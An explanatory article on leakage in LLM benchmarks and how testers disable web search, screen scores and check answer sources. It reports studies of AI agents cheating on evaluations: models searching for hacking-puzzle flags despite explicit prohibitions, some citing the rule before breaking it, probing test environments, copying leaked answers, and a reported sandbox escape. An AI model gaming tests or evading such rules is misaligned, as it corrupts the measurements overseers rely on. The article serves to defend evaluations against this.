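# Preventing data leakage in LLM benchmarks: disabling web search, screening accuracy for fluctuations and checking the sources of correct answers

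## How right answers can come from memory or from the web

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of items, each a question with a reference answer. Developers and outside testers publish the percentage of questions a model answers correctly as a measure of some ability, such as medical diagnosis or programming. The percentage measures that ability only if the model had no other way to get the answers. Leakage, or contamination, means that information about the answers reached the model. In training leakage, that information was in the model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. In search-time leakage, the model retrieves a web page during the test that reveals the answer.

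A medical question shows the difficulty. *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned case reports from ten medical journals into 1,113 diagnostic problems. One concerns a man in his mid-60s with palpitations, breathlessness and dizziness. Ultrasound shows a highly mobile strand, about 25 mm long, in the channel that carries blood from the heart to the aorta. The reference answer is accessory mitral valve tissue, a rare anomaly present from birth.

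A model can reach the right answer by reasoning. Normal pumping function makes a blood clot unlikely, and nothing in the history suggests an infected growth. That leaves a small tumour or stray tissue, and an abnormality of the mitral valve ring on the MRI scan makes stray tissue more likely. Zhu and colleagues print the full reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which took the first of these steps, mentioned "a congenital band", dropped the idea and ranked a tumour first.

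A model can also reach the right diagnosis from memory. Nielsen, Nørgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Imaging for the Diagnosis of Accessory Mitral Valve Tissue*, describe a man in his 60s with the same anomaly and much the same series of scans. Their report is probably the source of the item, although Zhu and colleagues do not name it and the abstract describes the patient as asymptomatic. A model whose training data included the report might simply associate these findings with this diagnosis. If a model with a search tool found the report by searching for the scan findings, it could read the diagnosis in the title and would need neither memory nor reasoning.

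A correct answer earns the same point whichever of the three routes produced it. Of the eight models whose answers Zhu and colleagues show for this case, only OpenAI's o3-mini ranked the right diagnosis first, and it listed five candidates without explaining how it reached them. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key. The examiner of a language model is worse off because they usually can't inspect what the model was trained on.

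### What a model has seen and what it can reach

A language model learns from a very large body of text, called its training data. Anthropic describes the training data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as text generated by other models. Outsiders cannot search that mix for a particular case report. Journal articles often end up in such data, so Zhu and colleagues worried that models might have memorised their cases.

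The training cutoff is the date after which the developer reports adding little or nothing to the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page for a model released in September 2026, lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026. When the two dates differ, a leakage check needs the training data cutoff, because the training data may contain answers even from a period it covers thinly.

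Cutoffs also differ between models. The same page gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5 and May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, so a case report from March 2026 is more likely to be in Opus 5's memory than in Sonnet 5's. By October, all four models in Anthropic's *Models overview* had June 2026 cutoffs, so a set of items recent enough to be safe in the spring no longer was.

A model's access to outside information during a test depends on how the tester runs it. A chat app adds its own features to the model, and according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the app may search the web without any instruction from the user. With an API (application programming interface), the tester's own program sends the requests, and the tester controls what they contain. In OpenAI's current API, the model can search the web only if the request lists web search among the available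 tools. The model may then issue a tool call, a structured request to an outside program, or answer without one, and the output includes an entry for each search. The specialised search models in OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface are an exception because they search before every answer.

In a closed-book run, the model has no search, files or other outside source. A run's transcript is its full record, including the model's visible reasoning, tool calls and the pages it retrieved.

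It also matters whether the model is open-weight or closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so a tester can run it on a machine with no network connection. A closed model is available only through the developer's service, so the tester has to rely on the settings and records that service offers. Publishing the parameters doesn't mean publishing the training data, so testers usually still don't know what either kind of model has read.

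### When prior knowledge counts as leakage

A model that learned cardiology from textbooks can legitimately use that knowledge to answer a cardiology question. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets the system reach the score by some route other than the capability the tester claims the score measures. The same memory can therefore be legitimate in one benchmark and leakage in another.

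A benchmark that claims to measure medical knowledge tests recall. DiagnosisArena claims to measure diagnostic reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues discarded any case that one of three models solved in either of two attempts, partly to remove cases that simple recall could settle. In a test of diagnostic reasoning, knowing that accessory mitral valve tissue exists and how it looks on a scan is part of the competence, but remembering that this particular patient had it is leakage.

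Tests that permit web search need a finer distinction between research and leakage, because reading published material is part of the task. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three grades of exposure. In the mildest, the search results contain only benchmark metadata, such as the benchmark's name or a question identifier. In the next, the model retrieves the wording of the question or the article it was based on, but not the labelled answer. In the worst, it retrieves both the question and the answer.

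The middle grade is the contentious one. In a test of literature search, the builder may want the model to find the original article, but in a test of diagnostic reasoning, the article in our example gives the diagnosis away. Before the first run, builders should write down what ability they claim to test and what material the model may use, because otherwise they can defend almost any suspicious answer afterwards.

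### Five routes to an answer

Angulo and colleagues identify five types of leakage, four that occur through training and one that occurs during the evaluation run. They sort the types by which remedy fails against each, which is more useful to a benchmark builder than ranking them by severity. They also provide a disclosure form and an audit of current practice.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Usual remedy |
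|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct | The item itself, in any form | A benchmark file with questions and answers in the training data | Keep the items private; remove them from training data |
| 2. Derivative | The document behind the item | The published case report | Trace the origin of items; write items that need several sources |
| 3. Temporal | The later outcome | The discovery of a gene that the item asks the model to predict | Use matters still unresolved at the cutoff |
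| 4. Distributional | The familiar pattern | A well-worn type of word problem with new names and numbers | Vary the items without changing the ability they test |
| 5. Acquired | The answer, during the run | A case report found by web search | Isolate the run; clean its environment; review transcripts |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually plain evidence of direct leakage. Qin and colleagues tested four open base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns models into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other items from the same test that were not in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the reference solutions and in one case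 the original's typing error. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA, but Qin and colleagues caution that finding nothing with this probe does not establish that the training data is clean.

Leakage is direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, and derivative otherwise. A paraphrase or translation of a benchmark item therefore counts as direct leakage. This matters in practice because filters that look for matching strings of words miss paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, to the level of GPT-4.

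Temporal leakage escapes such filters for a different reason. The model may have learned the outcome of an event during training, even if the question is newly written and shares no text with the training data.

The distributional type is the one that least clearly belongs on the list, because there is no leaked answer to find. Angulo and colleagues concede that it is close to the general question of whether a test measures what it should. Still, models that do well on new word problems often fail once someone changes the names and numbers or inserts an irrelevant clause, which suggests they had learned the template more than the method. It seems reasonable to check for this type and report it separately from the other training routes.

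Acquired leakage includes more than web search. A model may find the answer in the test environment, for instance in the version history of a software project that contains the later fix, or on the open web. It may also break out of the environment to look for the answer. Angulo and colleagues cite a single incident at this third level, in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing on a cyber-security benchmark escaped their sandbox. Accounts differ on whether the incident had anything to do with an answer key, and one incident cannot show how often such escapes happen. All three levels depend on the particular run, so a benchmark's builder cannot rule them out in advance for everyone who will use it.

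Keeping a test set private therefore only stops models from getting the items themselves. If Zhu and colleagues had never released their items, the report by Nielsen and colleagues would still be on the web, available to training crawls and search tools. An item about a future event would still lose its value once a newer model had learned the outcome, and models could still recognize a familiar template. Even the protection for the items lasts only while they stay private, and testing a closed model means sending them to its developer. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through web interfaces.

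### How much leakage adds to a score

The effect on a score follows from three quantities. Let f be the share of items that leaked, p(leaked) the model's accuracy on those items, and p(clean) its accuracy on the items to which it had no access. Then:

observed accuracy = f × p(leaked) + (1 − f) × p(clean)

If the leaked items are no easier or harder than the rest, the model would score p(clean) without leakage, so leakage inflates its score by f × (p(leaked) − p(clean)). Leakage thus helps a weak model more than a strong one. If a tenth of the items leak and the model gets 95% of them right, leakage adds half a point to a score that would have been 90% and five and a half points to one that would have been 40%.

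In the second case, suppose a builder writes 300 questions from case reports published before the model's training cutoff and 300 from reports published after it. Of the earlier questions, 60 leaked. The model correctly answers 95% of the leaked questions and 40% of the clean ones.

| Group | Items | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, leaked | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Before the cutoff, clean | 240 | 40% | 96 |
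| After the cutoff, clean | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| All | 600 | 45.5% | 273 |

The builder measures an accuracy of 45.5%, but the model's true accuracy is 40%. Without leakage, the model would have answered about 24 of the 60 leaked items correctly, so the other 33 correct answers on those items account for the whole excess. A rival model with no leaked items and a true accuracy of 43% would rank below it.

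The builder cannot determine the leakage rate or the model's true accuracy from the total score alone. A score of 45.5% also fits a model with no leakage and a true accuracy of 45.5%, or one with 30% of its items leaked and a true accuracy of about 24%.

Even with a complete list of leaked items, evaluators must choose how to correct the score. Qin and colleagues mark every detected leaked item wrong but keep it in the total. This lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moves it from first to last among the four models. The rule is deliberately harsh. In the 600-question example, it would give 216 out of 600, or 36%, which understates the model's ability. Dropping the 60 leaked items would give 216 out of 540, or 40%. Neither method corrects for leaked items that nobody has detected.

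### The order of the checks

A builder would normally deal with search first, since the tester controls it. The builder turns web search off and confirms from the transcripts that it was off. If the test has to allow search, the builder instead checks the retrieved pages and sets up a blocklist of sites or terms that the search tool must withhold from the model.

Once lookup is ruled out, memory is the main suspected source of the correct answers. Evaluators next run the accuracy-fluctuation screen, in which they compare accuracy across dates, wordings or runs and treat an unexplained change as a sign of leakage. In the example, they would first compare the 51% accuracy before the cutoff with the 40% after it. They would then test reworded questions and repeated runs, and finally try to prompt the model to reproduce the items directly.

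The source check is slower and comes later. For each correctly answered item, a person searches for published pages from which the model could have memorised or copied the answer. Finally, the builder calculates what the comparisons could have missed and reports it as the minimum detectable difference. This is the smallest true difference that a comparison of the given size would detect in 80% of repetitions, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

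## Turning web search off and confirming it is off

For a closed-book run, the tester has to remove every means by which the model could fetch outside material, and then keep records showing that it fetched nothing. With an open-weight model this is easy, because the tester can run it offline. With a closed model, the procedure is:

1. Call the model through the developer's API, not a chat app, and name an exact model version.
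2. Leave web search, page fetching and file search out of the request. Leave out code tools too, unless the task needs them.
3. If the task does need code, run it in a container (a sealed-off software environment) with no network connection and no copy of the answers.
4. Start a new session for each item, so that nothing carries over from earlier ones.
5. Save the complete request and the complete response for every item.
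6. Under the same settings, ask some control questions about events after the training cutoff.
7. Before scoring, look through the saved responses for tool calls, search results and citations. If an item has any, find the cause and run the item again.

### Search settings by provider

Most APIs now treat web search as a tool that the tester has to add to the request. Google does this for its Gemini models, and xAI does the same for Grok, according to its *Web Search*. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says that search is off in the Messages API unless the tester adds it, but on by default in Managed Agents, a service for running agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools.

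| Interface | Default | What turns search on | How to keep it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API | Off | `web_search` in the list of tools | Leave it out |
| OpenAI Agents API | Off | `web_search` in the agent's tools | Leave it out, or set its mode to `disabled` |
| OpenAI Chat Completions with `gpt-5-search-api` | Always on | Choosing this model | Choose another model |
| Anthropic Messages API | Off | `web_search` in the list of tools | Leave it out |
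| Anthropic Managed Agents | On | Nothing; the standard toolset includes it | Turn it off in the toolset |
| Google Gemini API | Off | `google_search` in the list of tools | Leave it out |
| xAI Responses API | Off | `web_search` in the list of tools | Leave it out |

Perplexity builds its products around search, so a tester there should assume that search is on until the response records show otherwise.

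Setting OpenAI's `external_web_access` to false blocks live web access, but the model can still search pages that OpenAI has already stored, which could well include a case report from 2024. The older `web_search_preview` tool ignores the setting and always searches the live web. The Agents API has three separate modes, named live, cached and disabled. If the tester leaves out the search tool, asking for a search in the prompt doesn't enable one.

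Settings also change, sometimes within months. xAI's earlier Live Search had a mode that the tester could set to "off", but xAI has since deprecated that interface. APIYI (2026), a reseller of model access, got only an error message when it tried the old field in July. In 2025 Anthropic required an organisation's administrator to enable web search before anyone could use it, but its current page doesn't mention this step. Google Cloud, which also offers Claude models, does block Claude's web search by default for projects that belong to an organisation, and any request that includes the tool fails with an error. This suits a benchmark well, because a mistake in the script stops the run instead of affecting the results unnoticed.

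### Routes that the search setting does not cover

Chat apps are the most common source of accidental web searches because they can search without being asked. The tester has no API request to save as evidence that search was off, and an answer without citations is weak evidence because the model may still have used search results.

Routing services sit between the tester and several providers, so that one script can call many models. Cloudflare's gateway, for instance, passes Anthropic's search tool along with the request and returns the search records in the response. Other routers translate one provider's search tool into another's. The request that reaches the provider may therefore differ from the one the tester wrote, and a search tool added in the router's own configuration won't appear in the tester's script. Calling the provider directly is safer for a closed-book run.

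Code tools matter more, because a model that can run commands on a machine with internet access can download a page without a search tool. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from late 2025 in which CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, found agents using their coding tools to look up solutions to a hacking benchmark online.

Larger agent systems often have several routes to the web. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a system for research mathematics with separate operations for tasks such as criticising a proof, repairing it and searching the literature. In one experiment, they disabled the literature operation to see how much it contributed. Zhao and colleagues point out that the system could still go online because the other operations kept their web tools, so it would be wrong to label that run "search off".

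The same system shows why local files belong on the list. Its working directory was the project's own repository, which held solutions from earlier runs. Zhao and colleagues gave the model a short list of permitted tools and automatically refused all others. They blocked the folders with stored solutions but let the model read other files. They also started every call with no memory of earlier conversations. For a later set of experiments, they started each run in an empty directory outside the repository, which is simpler and less error-prone.

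### Reading the records

After a closed-book run, the saved responses should contain no search entries at all. The entries look different for each provider.

OpenAI records each search as a `web_search_call`, usually with the query. For reasoning models, it also records each page the model opened or searched within. Citations are a less complete record because they cover only the most relevant pages, while the `sources` field lists every URL the model consulted.

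When a model searches the web, Anthropic's API returns one block with the query and another with the results, and adds a count of web searches to the usage figures. Testers should leave the `response_inclusion` setting at its default, because "excluded" omits the blocks for searches that the model made from inside code that finished running. Recent versions of the web search tool run searches that way by default.

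When a Gemini response is successfully grounded in search results, Google attaches a `groundingMetadata` field with the queries, results and citations. The model might also have searched without using what it found, so a missing field is weaker evidence that no search took place than a missing search entry is with OpenAI. Keeping the request is therefore particularly important with Gemini, because it shows whether the search tool was available.

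These records cover only the provider's own search tool. If the model downloads a page with a command in the tester's container, the provider's search log stays empty, and the download appears only among the commands or in the container's network traffic. The tester should save both. Web addresses in the answer don't reliably show whether the model used the web, because it can write an address from memory, invent one, or use a page without citing it.

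The tester should also record the date, the exact model version, the version of every tool and all parameters. Anthropic's search tool, for example, has three dated versions that behave differently. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a jump in the score came from the model or from a changed default setting.

### Control questions

A control question is about something that happened after the model's training cutoff. Without search, the model should answer it wrongly or output "I don't know". The question tests the whole chain from script to router to provider, including parts that the tester cannot see.

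The questions have to be ones that would make the model search if it could. According to OpenAI, a model with web search enabled will typically use it when a prompt asks for information beyond the cutoff. Anthropic says Claude searches for things such as recent events and current prices, but answers questions about established facts directly. A control question about a chemical formula would therefore not show whether search is off. The answers should also be hard to guess, such as the exact score of a match or the name of a new appointee. Yes-or-no questions are unsuitable because half the guesses will be right.

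It helps to ask the same questions once with search on. If the model then searches and answers correctly, its failure in the closed-book run is evidence that search was off. If it fails both times, the questions were too hard or too obscure.

Control questions can miss a fault in several ways. The model may have a search tool but not use it for these questions. A tool restricted to stored pages may have nothing on last week's election but still hold the case report behind a benchmark item. The fault may also be intermittent. If a router gives the model search on 5% of requests, and the model always finds the answer when it can search, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that twenty control questions would all fail to detect the fault. It takes 59 questions to bring that risk below 5%. The saved responses cover every item in the benchmark, so they are the better check for faults of this kind.

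A control question can also raise a false alarm. If a model answers correctly and the records contain no search, the answer may have come from memory. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested how well models forecast events whose outcomes were already known, and picked models with advertised cutoffs before the forecast dates so that they would not know the outcomes. Murphy cautions that this is no proof, because the later stages of training may have used newer material. A clean result on the control questions doesn't rule out training leakage either. Murphy also scanned the models' visible reasoning for facts from after the cutoff, and notes that finding none cannot rule out that a model remembered the outcome.

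### Why an instruction is no substitute

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, had to leave search on and rely on instructions in the prompt, because most of the systems they tested were finished research products with search built in. The prompts asked for encyclopedia articles on 100 subjects and prohibited any use of Wikipedia. The researchers compared the results with recent Wikipedia articles that had passed the site's quality review, and counted how many statements in each system's articles cited the Wikipedia page the article was supposed to match.

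| Research system | Underlying model | Statements citing the forbidden page |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Not stated | 33.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7% |
| Qwen | Qwen 3 Max | 4.7% |
| LangChain (open source) | GPT-4.1 | 1.1% |
| LangChain (open source) | GPT-5 | 0.1% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.8% |
| Doubao | Not stated | 0% |
| Grok | Not stated | 0% |

These figures are minimums, because a system that read the page but cited another source, or none, counts as compliant. Even the zeros for Doubao and Grok do not establish that those systems did not read the page. Wang and colleagues removed the statements that cited the page before measuring how many of Wikipedia's facts each system had found, but this corrects only for violations that appear in the citations.

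The systems in that study date from December 2025, so its results may not hold for newer models or firmer wording. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested the wording in a study published in July 2026. They gave 22 models from seven providers 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. In each one, the model must exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string, the "flag". The puzzles come from public competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and people have since posted solutions online. Every model had a command line, Python, and tools for searching the web and fetching pages.

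Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model on each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt contained no rule about cheating. The standard prompt contained instructions to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The severe prompt contained a notice that the test was monitored, a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. They analysed 1,495 of the 1,518 transcripts, leaving out one model's 23 runs under the standard prompt because that model stopped without attempting the tasks.

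Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every transcript to find the cheating. It tended to miss things in long transcripts, so a program then searched for telltale patterns, such as a competition's name in a search query. The model rechecked the cases where the two results differed, and a person decided any that were still unresolved. Searching for the particular puzzle counted as cheating, even if the search found nothing, but looking up a general technique did not.

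| | No rule | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks passed | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Of these, passed with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Tasks with web cheating | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Tasks with probing of the test environment | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The baseline figure of 33.0% is the rate when a tester leaves search on and gives no instructions. Nobody had told the models what was off limits at that point, so 18.6% is the first figure that measures disobedience. The 8.5% is more telling because by then the prompt had spelled out what the model must not do. In seven of the remaining cases, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

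The instructions reduced cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks in the baseline, 11 of them with cheating, and 20 under the standard prompt, none with cheating. The rise in clean passes doesn't mean that the models became more capable, because a model that looked up a solution in the baseline got no credit for a clean pass, even if it could have solved the puzzle unaided.

Results for individual models are less certain. Kouremetis (2026), in the blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, reported that the prompts increased cheating in four models. The full paper attributes these small increases to chance. With one attempt per task, two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance alone.

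For a closed-book run, the lower rows of the table matter most. Web cheating fell by 84% under the severe prompt, but 25 cases remained. Removing the web tools and the network connection would have prevented them. It would not have stopped models from looking for the flag in their own test environment, so the container must not hold the answers. Network isolation can also fail, as it did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. It still makes sense to use both the technical barrier and the instruction, with the instruction as a supplement.

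### What the provider learns from the test

Turning web search off stops the model from retrieving material online, but the provider still receives the questions. Builders of a private benchmark should therefore check what the provider keeps before they send the first question.

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) assembled ten research questions in mathematics for *First Proof*. Each came from the work of one of the eleven authors, who had a proof that had never appeared online or in a talk. They chose the ten after testing about 20 questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They also used these tests to screen for leakage, keeping a question only if the models did not find an existing answer that the authors had missed.

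Before the trials, the authors switched off the option that lets Google and OpenAI train on conversations, but the companies still stored them. By the authors' account, Google kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The authors also read the terms of service as allowing longer storage in some cases. OpenAI could keep a chat for more than 30 days once it had removed the link to the user, and Google could keep a chat for up to three years if its reviewers had read it. The authors posted their own proofs in encrypted form and made them readable on February 13, 2026, about a week after releasing the questions.

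These precautions protect the reference answers better than the questions. The companies never received the authors' proofs, but they did receive the questions sent to their models and the models' replies. If a model solved a question, the company's records then contained a correct solution. A benchmark builder can limit this exposure by sending only a sample of the questions during development and running the full set once, at the end.

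Turning web search off also keeps the benchmark items more private, because search sends queries to another recipient, and a query can contain half the question. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, warns that web search there goes through Bing and that its Data Protection Addendum does not apply to the data sent to Bing.

### What remains when search is off

Zhao and colleagues used their mathematics system both with and without web access, which call for different safeguards. For the First Proof questions, they allowed the system to consult the literature, although the solutions were already public. A person reviewed every address the system requested and compared the page with the problem. The reviewer rejected official solutions, papers and forum posts that contained or described a solution, copies of such pages, and anything that revealed the proof strategy. Zhao and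 colleagues preferred this to a fixed blocklist because an acceptable site may have one page that discusses the problem. They kept the list of reviewed addresses so that others could audit it. This much manual work is feasible for a set of ten problems, but it depends on the reviewer recognising a solution, which is not always easy in research mathematics.

Memorization was less of a concern for these questions because the first set came out in February 2026, after the August 2025 training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that worked on it.

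For another benchmark, Formal Conjectures, Zhao and colleagues turned off web search and page fetching altogether. The benchmark consists of mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The researchers sampled 300 statements that mathematicians had already settled. Their system produced valid proofs for 213 of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 on its own did so for 121. The computer check guarantees that these proofs are correct, but it does not show whether the model worked them out or had read them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may have been public before the model's training cutoff, and that disabling search does not affect what the model already remembers.

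## Checking retrieved pages when the test allows web search

Some benchmarks measure how well a model finds information on the web, so the tester cannot turn search off. OpenAI's BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions meant to require long searches. The tester instead has to keep the model away from pages that give away the answers while letting it search the rest of the web.

A blocklist withholds sites known to leak answers, and a date filter withholds pages newer than a chosen day. A frozen collection replaces the live web with a fixed set of stored pages. Some leaks will get through whichever method the tester uses, so the tester reviews the transcripts after the run.

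| Control | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Regular upkeep; loss of useful pages on blocked sites | Copies on sites that nobody has listed |
| Date filter | Loss of newer material | Old pages with later additions; pages with wrong dates |
| Frozen collection | Gathering the pages; gaps in the evidence | Answers already in the collection |
| Transcript review | Fees for a reviewing model; staff time | Leaks that the reviewer overlooks or the records omit |

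### Blocklists

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a search leads a model to a copy of the test. In May and June 2025, the researchers, from the data company Scale AI, ran three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks that were originally used for models without search. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and the researchers ran the whole set four times, for a total of 1,792 attempts. They chose Perplexity because its API lets a tester block sites, restrict the search to named sites and filter by date.

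A short program checked the saved addresses of all the pages the agent retrieved in each attempt. It marked the attempt as contaminated if any address was on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and also contained part of the benchmark's name, such as "hle" or "gpqa".

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
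| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

Han and colleagues summarise these results as about 3% of questions. That fits HLE, but the rate across all nine runs combined is 2.1%. The program would count a Hugging Face dataset about athletes as a copy of HLE, because "athlete" contains "hle", and it misses all copies on other sites.

In one transcript, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer to an HLE question, found a copy of the benchmark uploaded without access restrictions, and replaced its own wrong answer with the listed one. On HLE, this agent's accuracy was over 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Pro's was over 10 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions.

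Questions whose copies are easy to find may also be easier to answer, which could explain gaps like these. Han and colleagues therefore ran the contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This is better evidence because it compares the same questions with and without access to the site.

The effect on the total score is much smaller. If the 15% means percentage points, a leak on 3.4% of the HLE questions adds about half a point to the score (0.034 × 15), which can still change the order of two closely matched models. The rates also depend on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

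To find out how much leakage came from elsewhere, the researchers ran the three Perplexity agents under five search conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could search | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Baseline |
| No search | Nothing | Accuracy from memory and reasoning alone |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | What the site contributes to the score |
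| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | The most that the site could contribute |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated before the benchmark's release | What later pages contribute |

With search, Sonar Deep Research roughly tripled its HLE score and more than doubled its SimpleQA score. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain, so most of the useful pages, and possibly other leaked answers, were elsewhere, such as in blogs, mirrors and research papers that print sample questions.

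The date cutoff also lowered scores on both benchmarks, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but they stayed well above those without search. Pages that appeared after the benchmark's release evidently helped. Some were probably copies or discussions of the questions, but others may have been ordinary new articles, and the experiment cannot separate the two. GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition, because the agents could answer most of those questions without the web.

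Blocking one site also fails because copies spread to others. Users must request access to HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face, but anyone with access can upload the files again. Many benchmark files contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the canary string removed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests before release, prints the complete blocklist that Anthropic used for HLE. The list applies to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. A program removes the slashes from each address, converts it to lower case and blocks it if it contains any of 27 patterns. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI's website and several study-help services. Others cover a single page, such as the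 paper that introduced HLE, a post on X or a thread on the forum Hacker News.

The single-page entries suggest that people add pages to such lists as they find leaks. A list built this way omits leaks that nobody has found yet, and it will be least complete for a new benchmark. Publishing the list lets other testers repeat the run under the same conditions, but it also shows them, and any model that reads it, which pages discuss the test.

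Text matching can also block too much. The pattern `hf.co`, Hugging Face's short address, also matches any site whose address ends in "hf.com". Blocking all of Hugging Face or GitHub does little harm in a medical test. In a test about machine learning or software, it would remove documentation that the model could legitimately use, so blocking individual folders would be better.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that applies blocking rules to search agents at more points. When the agent tries to open a page, the program blocks known dataset pages and any address containing a benchmark's name. It applies the same rules to the agent's search queries and to the list of results. The results need filtering too because the extracts under each link can contain the answer, even if the agent never opens the page.

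### Date filters

A date filter limits search results to pages from before a chosen day. Researchers often use one in forecasting tests on past events to keep the model from reading about the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined two such filters, Google's `before:` operator and DuckDuckGo's date range.

The researchers took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and set each question's cutoff to the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and they downloaded about 100 pages per question from each search engine. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated every page from 0 to 4 for how much it revealed about the outcome. A 3 means the page contains strong evidence from after the cutoff, and a 4 means it directly reveals the outcome.

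| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 393 | 389 |
| Pages downloaded | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people checked the model's ratings of 134 pages. Its ratings matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same rating, and most of the others differed by one step. Individual ratings are therefore uncertain, but errors of that size would not make the filters look safe.

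El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information got past the filters:

- **Updated pages.** For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017. Its operators had since added launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** An article from 2016 contained nothing from after the cutoff, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
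- **Telling omissions.** For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025. It listed no war, so the model could infer the answer.
- **Wrong dates.** A page about NATO gave 2020 as the date of its last update, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

Checking the date printed on each page also fails to catch the last of these. The problem is worse for older pages, because people have had more time to add to them. With Google, 46.3% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 26.6% for questions from 2025.

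The researchers then measured how much the leaked pages improved forecasts. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages rated 3 or 4.

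This comparison probably overstates the effect on an ordinary test. The researchers chose questions for which they had already found a page revealing the outcome, and they gave the model the leaking pages without the harmless ones around them. The same model did both the rating and the forecasting, so it may have misread some pages the same way in both tasks. Even so, the gap is large enough that a score obtained with a date filter alone is weak evidence of forecasting ability.

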